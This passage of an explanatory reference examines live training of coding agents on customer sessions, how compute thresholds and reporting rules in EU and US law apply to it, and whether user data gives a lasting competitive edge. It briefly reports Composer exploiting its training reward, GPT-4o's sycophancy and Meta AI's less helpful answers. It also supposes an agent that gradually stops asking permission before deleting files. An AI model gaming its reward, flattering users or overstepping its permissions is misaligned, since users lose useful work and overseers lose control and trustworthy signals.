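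The Composer-like loop would need approval after about two days and would reach the ban after seven months, if the count starts at zero. But many models are already over the limit. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. If the count included that earlier training, developers could not update these models even once. The draft avoids this problem with a separate limit that counts only post-training. A limit of 10²³ FLOP, for example, would let the loop run for about three weeks.

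The agreement would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would first determine whether chips are running a model or training one. In a live loop, the same session serves both purposes. The chips do ordinary inference when they answer a customer's request, and the session becomes training data only when the company trains on the log. Inspectors would also have to check how the company uses its logs.

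Scher and colleagues warn that new methods that make "much better use of inference or fine-tuning operations" would threaten the agreement and its verification. They propose restricting research into such methods and having inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods. Under these rules, a government could prohibit live training directly, however little compute it used.

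The table applies each rule to the Composer-like loop. The times are based only on the compute used for updates, counted from zero. Including the compute used to serve the same sessions would shorten them by a quarter.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Do updates count? | Does serving customers count? | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, approval | 10²² | Yes | No | 2 days |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Yes | No | 3 weeks |
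| MIRI draft, ban | 10²⁴ | Yes | No | 7 months |
| EU, modified model | A third of the original's compute | Yes, but perhaps each update separately | Unclear | 1 year, if the original took 5 × 10²⁴ |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Probably | Unclear | 6 years |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Yes | Not mentioned | 60 years |

These times would fall if the loop grew. Jackson and colleagues mention 10- to 100-fold increases in inference volume. With ten times as many tokens in each cycle, the loop would use 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven months and 10²⁶ in six years. Even then, small updates like Echo's would add very little compute. A developer could run one every day for almost seven years before reaching 10²² FLOP.

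### A new checkpoint every five hours

Even when a model is covered, the reporting rules may be hard to apply to frequent updates. In California and New York, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A thorough assessment can easily take longer than the five hours between two of Composer's checkpoints.

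Neither law defines a substantial modification. Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. A developer that compares each checkpoint only with the one before may never need to report again. Suppose an agent asks for permission before deleting files in 90% of cases, and each update lowers this rate by 0.1 percentage points. No single update looks important, but after 100 updates, or about three weeks, the rate is 80%.

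The developer could avoid this by comparing each checkpoint with the last one it assessed in full. It could also repeat the assessment after a fixed period or amount of training. Assessing the Composer-like loop every 10²³ FLOP would mean about 17 assessments a year. But behaviour can change a lot with little compute. OpenAI attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to changes such as a new reward, not to the amount of training.

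Automatic tests on every checkpoint would catch some of these changes. Cursor already tests for declines in quality, but catastrophic risk would need different tests, because an agent that becomes better at breaking into computer systems might also score higher on a coding benchmark.

The EU's approach fits continuous training better because it doesn't depend on identifying a new version. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines don't specify the length of these intervals, and a training loop that releases checkpoints automatically may involve few key decisions.

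Some duties in the American laws don't depend on releases either. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York, and large developers must review their frameworks every year. New York can also fine a large developer that breaks its framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. So if a large developer committed in its framework to reassessing its model after a certain amount of live training, New York could fine it for failing to do so.

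### The same compute with different data

Suppose two companies each fine-tune the same model on 100 million tokens. One uses closing brackets and other trivial completions, while the other uses experienced developers' corrections to faulty code. Both use 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but only the second model is likely to become much better. The content of the data also matters for safety, because sessions in which security professionals find and exploit weaknesses would teach a model far more about hacking than the same number of tokens about web page layouts.

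The published results don't follow compute closely either. By the estimates above, Echo's training took less than half a percent of the compute in a single Composer cycle, yet Echo's reported gain in accept rate was large and Composer's reported gains were small. The two companies measured different things, but nobody could have predicted either result from the number of operations.

Regulators have other tools. The EU's required summary of training content should show whether a provider used customers' sessions, though perhaps not what the model learned from them. The Commission can also classify a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This would cover a model that had learned a lot from a small amount of excellent data, but only if testing had shown how capable it was.

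### Could regulators watch the chips instead?

Supporters of compute rules can reply that live training is hard to hide, because a developer needs a product with many users, which regulators can see, and chips to serve them. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developing the most advanced models takes thousands of them. On this view, it matters less whether the law counts every customer session, because regulators already know about the companies able to run live training on a large scale.

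The argument is fairly convincing for a company like Cursor, but mainly because of the product. At the speed the Commission assumes for an H100, about 110 GPUs running continuously could perform the loop's updates, and another 36 could serve the sessions used in training. The real numbers would be higher, because serving uses chips less efficiently and a trillion-parameter model needs a lot of memory. Even so, a few hundred chips would be easy to overlook among the thousands needed to train the original model.

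The argument is weaker for small models. CodeBuddy handled about 2.73 million requests a day from Tencent's staff. At 2,000 tokens per request, the computation would occupy fewer than two H100s, although Tencent would need more to answer quickly at peak times. Adding Echo's two hours of training would make no visible difference. Supporters can reply, probably correctly for now, that this doesn't matter because a small completion model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP models with about 4 × 10²² FLOP.

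If an agent and its model ran entirely on customers' computers, the customers would provide the compute for the rollouts, and the developer would need chips only for the updates. OpenClaw's model still runs on a server. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. But the developer would still have to collect the logs and send out new weights, and outsiders can observe such traffic, as Cereblab did when it caught Grok Build uploading repositories.

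The most difficult case for regulators may be a developer that trains a model on its own employees' work, as Tencent did with Echo. A company with thousands of engineers can collect plenty of sessions without a public product, and the chips that serve those engineers are in the same data centres as the company's other computing. Under California's law, a model counts as deployed only when its developer makes it available to a third party, so a model used only by staff requires no transparency report. A large frontier developer must still send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The EU also treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service for others. A coding agent that writes most of a company's software could well meet that test.

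## Whether a user base gives a growing advantage

Live training needs so little compute that a company could pull far ahead of its competitors without crossing any new compute threshold, but only if its lead grew with use. The usual argument that it would grow is that a better coding model attracts more users, their sessions provide more signal, and training on that signal improves the model again. Dong and colleagues call this loop self-reinforcing and suggest that the leading agent may be the one that learns most efficiently from its use, even if another has more pretraining data.

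Whether a user base gives a growing advantage depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish and how strongly users respond to a better product. Many executives believe that data from users improves the product, which then attracts more users, but "this thinking is usually wrong", according to an article by the economist Andrei Hagiu quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*.

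### A simple model of the loop

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are examples, not estimates. Let D be the interaction data a company has accumulated, and let the quality of its model be

Q = D^b

If b is 0.1, twice the data raises quality by 7%, and ten times the data raises it by 26%. New data arrive at a rate of Q^e, where e measures how strongly use responds to quality. If e is 2, a model that is 10% better attracts 21% more use. Combining the two gives the growth of the data over time:

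dD/dt = D^(be)

The loop compounds only if b times e is at least 1. At exactly 1, data grow exponentially. Below 1, they grow only as a power of time t:

D ∝ t^(1/(1 − be)) and Q ∝ t^(b/(1 − be))

With b = 0.1 and e = 2, data grow as t^1.25 and quality as t^0.125. If better quality attracted no extra use, quality would still grow as t^0.1. So when the product is ten times as old, its quality has risen by 33% with the loop and 26% without it. With b = 0.1, growth would be exponential only if e were 10, meaning that a 10% better model would attract 2.6 times as much use.

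Below the threshold, a company that attracts ten times as much use as a competitor at any given quality ends up 33% better, and this percentage never grows. An incumbent that began two years before an otherwise identical entrant is 15% better after the entrant's first year but only 2% better after the entrant's tenth. In the exponential case, the incumbent would keep its full percentage lead for as long as the growth continued, but the growth would have to end because the number of developers is limited.

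### What the published cases measured

The loop also requires each round of training to add something to the last. The cases in the table provide little evidence of that.

| Case | Signal | Update method | Measured gain | Measured by | Did repeated rounds keep adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepts and rejects | Policy gradient, with rounds of 1.5 to 2 hours | 28% higher accept rate, 21% fewer suggestions | Cursor | Not reported |
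| Tencent's Echo | Code that users ended up with | Supervised fine-tuning on 50,000 examples | Accept rate from 25.7% to 35.7% among staff | Tencent | Unclear, because the method changed during the five months |
| Composer 1.5 | Reactions to agent sessions | Reinforcement learning, with rounds of about five hours | Persisting edits +2.28%, dissatisfied messages −3.13%, latency −10.3% | Cursor, in an A/B test | Not reported for these measures |
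| OpenClaw-RL | Replies from simulated users | Scores and hints | Preferences learned in about 10 sessions | Its developers | Only until the model had learned a fixed preference |
| Meta AI | Hearts | Reinforcement learning on predicted hearts | 28% more hearts, less helpful answers | Meta, in an A/B test | Not tested |
| Grok 4.5 | Stored sessions | Learning to predict the session text | None published | Nobody | Not tested |

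The 2.28% increase in Composer's persistence rate can't be the gain from each checkpoint. Cursor could release a checkpoint every five hours, or 144 in a 30-day month. If each one raised the rate by 2.28%, the rate would be 1.0228¹⁴⁴ ≈ 26 times as high after a month. A rate that started at 60% would pass 100% within five days.

If the gain instead took a month of rounds, the average checkpoint added about 0.016%. Cursor could hardly detect that, because distinguishing it from chance would take about 200 million edits in each group, compared with about 10,000 for a 2.28% rise. A company that trains this way must therefore release most of its checkpoints without knowing whether each is better than the one before.

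Jackson and colleagues publish a chart of Composer's training score over successive checkpoints. But a training score reflects the reward, which Composer learned to exploit at least twice. Cursor could get better evidence by keeping a small group of users on one checkpoint and comparing that checkpoint with the newest one after one, two and four months. If the gap stopped growing after the first month, the later rounds of training would be adding nothing.

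### How firms compete when they learn from customers

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, analyse two firms that compete on price for the same customers in each period. A firm's product has a basic value s, plus a value f(N) that the firm added by learning from N earlier periods of sales. All customers choose the better offer, so the firm that wins a period gets all of that period's data.

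When firms apply what they learn from each customer to all the others, the model supports the loop. A firm that wins one period wins every later one, and its advantage grows. However, the firm with more data doesn't always win the first period. The winner is the firm with the higher value of

s + (1 − δ) · [f(N) + δ f(N + 1) + δ² f(N + 2) + …]

where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that firms give to the next period relative to the current one. The formula averages what the firm would offer now and in the future if it kept winning.

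Suppose two coding agents have the same basic value. The incumbent has learned all it can, and that learning is worth 10 to its customers. The entrant's learning is worth only 4, but its better training method adds 2 each period until the total reaches 14. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the entrant's discounted average is 11.4 and it takes the market, at first by charging less than its costs. If δ is 0.5, its average is only 5.9 and the incumbent wins. A latecomer with better methods can therefore overtake a firm with more data if it can afford early losses, which in practice favours latecomers with rich owners.

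A firm may also learn things that are useful only to the customer they came from. *Is knowledge power?*, by Hagiu and Wright, gives the example of a smart thermostat, which learns one household's habits. Such learning makes switching harder for existing customers but doesn't help the firm win new ones. Hagiu and Wright expect a firm to be best protected from competitors when it also learns things that improve the product for everyone.

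Hagiu and Wright's working paper also covers products that improve while customers are still using them, as Composer does. Customers then care how many others will choose the same product, so a firm can win partly because people expect it to. But in *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright consider these effects usually weaker than ordinary network effects, such as those of a telephone network, and less likely to lock customers in.

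Because the model has all customers go to one firm, small differences in quality have an extremely large effect on usage. Coding tools don't fit this assumption, since Cursor itself sells access to its competitors' models.

### Evidence from web search

Search engines have learned from users for much longer than coding agents have, so the evidence on how much user data helps is better for search. People's clicks show which results were useful, and the engine can rank those results higher next time.

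Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for the same queries using 12 amounts of user data, from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. Human assessors rated a sample of the results without knowing where they came from. For popular queries, quality stopped improving at about 20% of the data, and Cliqz did about as well as Google. For rare queries, which were each typed only about once a week and made up 74% of the traffic, quality was still rising at 100%, and Cliqz was much worse than Google.

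Bing is much larger than Cliqz and would gain little from more data. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used Bing's internal logs to estimate how results for new queries improve as data accumulate. The improvement was logarithmic, with each doubling of the data adding the same small amount. With Google's data, the share of Bing searches that lead to a click would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. They describe this estimate as more speculative than their other results because it rests on strong assumptions.

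The estimate gives a rough value for b in the growth model. Bing has 11% of the market in the analysis, so adding Google's data might give it about nine times as much data. If clicks measure quality, a 5.5% improvement from nine times the data implies that b is about 0.02. The loop would then compound only if e were about 40.

Searchers also respond weakly to quality. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the Google users they had paid to switch to Bing. Bing's share in that group fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, although the data are consistent with a fall of up to 9 points. Habit and unfamiliarity mattered more. Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% without inattention, switching costs and wrong beliefs about quality, but access to Google's data would hardly change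 it.

The two papers therefore differ on whether large search engines should have to share their data. Klein and colleagues consider sharing necessary for competition, though probably not sufficient. Hagiu and Wright point out a possible drawback, since an entrant that expects to receive the data has less reason to win customers with low prices. The EU's Digital Markets Act already gives smaller search engines a right to request such data. For coding agents, sharing would be harder to arrange because sessions contain customers' private code.

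### What carries over to coding agents

A search engine learns mainly from clicks on the same query or similar ones, but a language model can apply a lesson much more widely. If it learns from the checkout session to look for other uses of a function before changing it, that habit helps in almost any project. A few thousand sessions may be enough to teach such habits, as with popular queries. Learning the web shop's rounding rules, however, helps only with work for that shop.

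A large user base should help most with problems that are rare but not unique to one customer, such as a bug in an obscure library. If the bug comes up in one session in 100,000, a company with a million sessions a day sees it ten times a day, while a company with 10,000 sees it once every ten days. A model can learn very little from a single user's reaction because such reactions are noisy.

Small improvements on rare problems can also be worth more than they seem. Hagiu and Wright note that going from 99% to 99.99% accuracy in driver assistance has enormous value because lives depend on it. Something similar may be true of an agent that works alone for hours. If a session has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 61% of sessions, and one that gets 99.9% right completes 95%. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the difference would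 be smaller.

Coding data lose value faster than click data, at least for reinforcement learning. Cursor needs reactions to the current checkpoint, so last month's rewards are of little use. When it replaced the model underneath Composer with Kimi K2.5, it also couldn't transfer the old weights, including everything learned from users. Cursor can still get some use from the logs as text, and from the tests and reward designs it developed.

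Suppose a fixed share of the data in the growth model loses its value each month. Quality then levels off once new data only replace the data that have lost their value. The company with ten times the users still ends up 33% better, but the advantage of starting earlier eventually disappears.

Live training probably has a minimum scale, too. Hagiu and Wright's working paper includes a case in which firms learn nothing until they have a certain amount of data, then learn steadily up to a limit. Composer's training resembles this case, because Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress. Beyond the minimum, having ten times as many users reduces the random error in the average reward only by a factor of about three. A small startup may therefore be unable to copy Cursor's method, and a difference in user numbers between two large companies may hardly matter.

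### The case for a lasting advantage

Rare tasks are probably the best argument that a user base gives an advantage. Another argument is that users' reactions to agents are hard to get elsewhere. Hagiu and Wright describe x.ai, a startup whose software arranged meetings by email. Its founder wasn't worried about Google's huge store of emails, because none of them showed how people respond to a software agent. Similarly, public code shows what developers wrote but not how they reacted to an agent's attempt.

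Private code is a weaker argument for a growing advantage. Competitors can't easily obtain it, but business contracts and opt-outs keep much of it out of training. Lessons about one customer's code can also be stored as written notes, which worked as well as training when each simulated user of OpenClaw-RL had a separate model. A customer could copy these notes to a competitor's agent, so they may not even make switching harder.

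Wang and colleagues report a small sign of learning across users. Their model adapted in fewer sessions when three simulated users shared it. However, the model updated after every 16 samples, and three users supply samples faster than one, so the shared model may have adapted sooner only because it had more training by the same point. Results from three users also can't show whether the benefit would keep growing with thousands.

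The price of Cursor doesn't show whether a user base gives a growing advantage either. SpaceX agreed to pay about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor the year before (The Indian Express, 2026), but revenue growth could explain the increase even if Cursor's user data added nothing to it.

Users can also give a company an advantage unrelated to training on their sessions. Their subscriptions pay for compute. Semafor points out that if customers choose Grok or Cursor's own models, SpaceX can keep money that would otherwise go to outside suppliers. Cursor can also direct sessions to Composer through its Auto setting. This revenue and distribution loop could be stronger than the data loop, and an outside observer would struggle to tell them apart.

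### Progress without a large user base

Cursor's history is some of the best evidence that the advantage is limited. Cursor handled 400 million Tab requests a day but still built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, which has no code editor with a user base like Cursor's. By Moonshot's measurement, Kimi was already almost as good as Composer 2 on SWE-bench Multilingual, though Cursor measured a larger gap. A developer can therefore build a strong coding model without years of editor logs, but possibly not without any interaction data, since Moonshot may have learned from users in other ways, for example through its chatbot.

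Cursor then improved Composer mostly through its own training. The Indian Express reports that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi. If Kimi took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the earlier example, Cursor's share would be 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The live loop estimated in the section on compute rules would take almost nine years to use that much. This comparison doesn't measure how much the model learned from each operation, but Cursor evidently did not consider live training a substitute for pretraining and simulation on a much larger scale.

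Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on many more synthetic tasks than its predecessor and reported that the score on SWE-bench Multilingual rose from 73.7% to 79.8%. This kind of benchmark favours simulated training, since both use tasks with automatic checks. Still, a competitor with enough compute could build synthetic tasks without having any customers.

Smaller groups can use the same approach. Wang and colleagues trained their coding agent on public software problems, with eight attempts at each of eight tasks in every training step. Luo and colleagues used reminders built from failed attempts. Neither agent comes close to the best commercial ones, but both groups got their training signal from tests and program output instead of customers. GitHub has many customers, but it still chose a language model to grade its completion model.

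These substitutes work less well where quality depends on what a person wanted, as with explanations and clarifying questions. A large user base may therefore give a lasting lead in these areas, even if competitors catch up on harder technical work. But each user will provide less feedback as agents take on longer tasks and users respond less often.

Cursor concluded that it needed far more compute. In May 2026, while it was already training on live sessions, it announced that it was working with SpaceXAI on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much total compute. This is evidence against the view that Cursor's users alone would keep it ahead. It fits the view that data and compute are each worth more in combination, since a larger model may learn more from the same sessions.

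SpaceX had both by the summer, when it released Grok 4.5, which it had trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data. A month later, Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. He wanted to motivate these new employees, and one model is only an early test of whether a user base gives an advantage. But several of those competitors also run popular coding agents, so Cursor's logs may have given SpaceX the kind of data its rivals already had.
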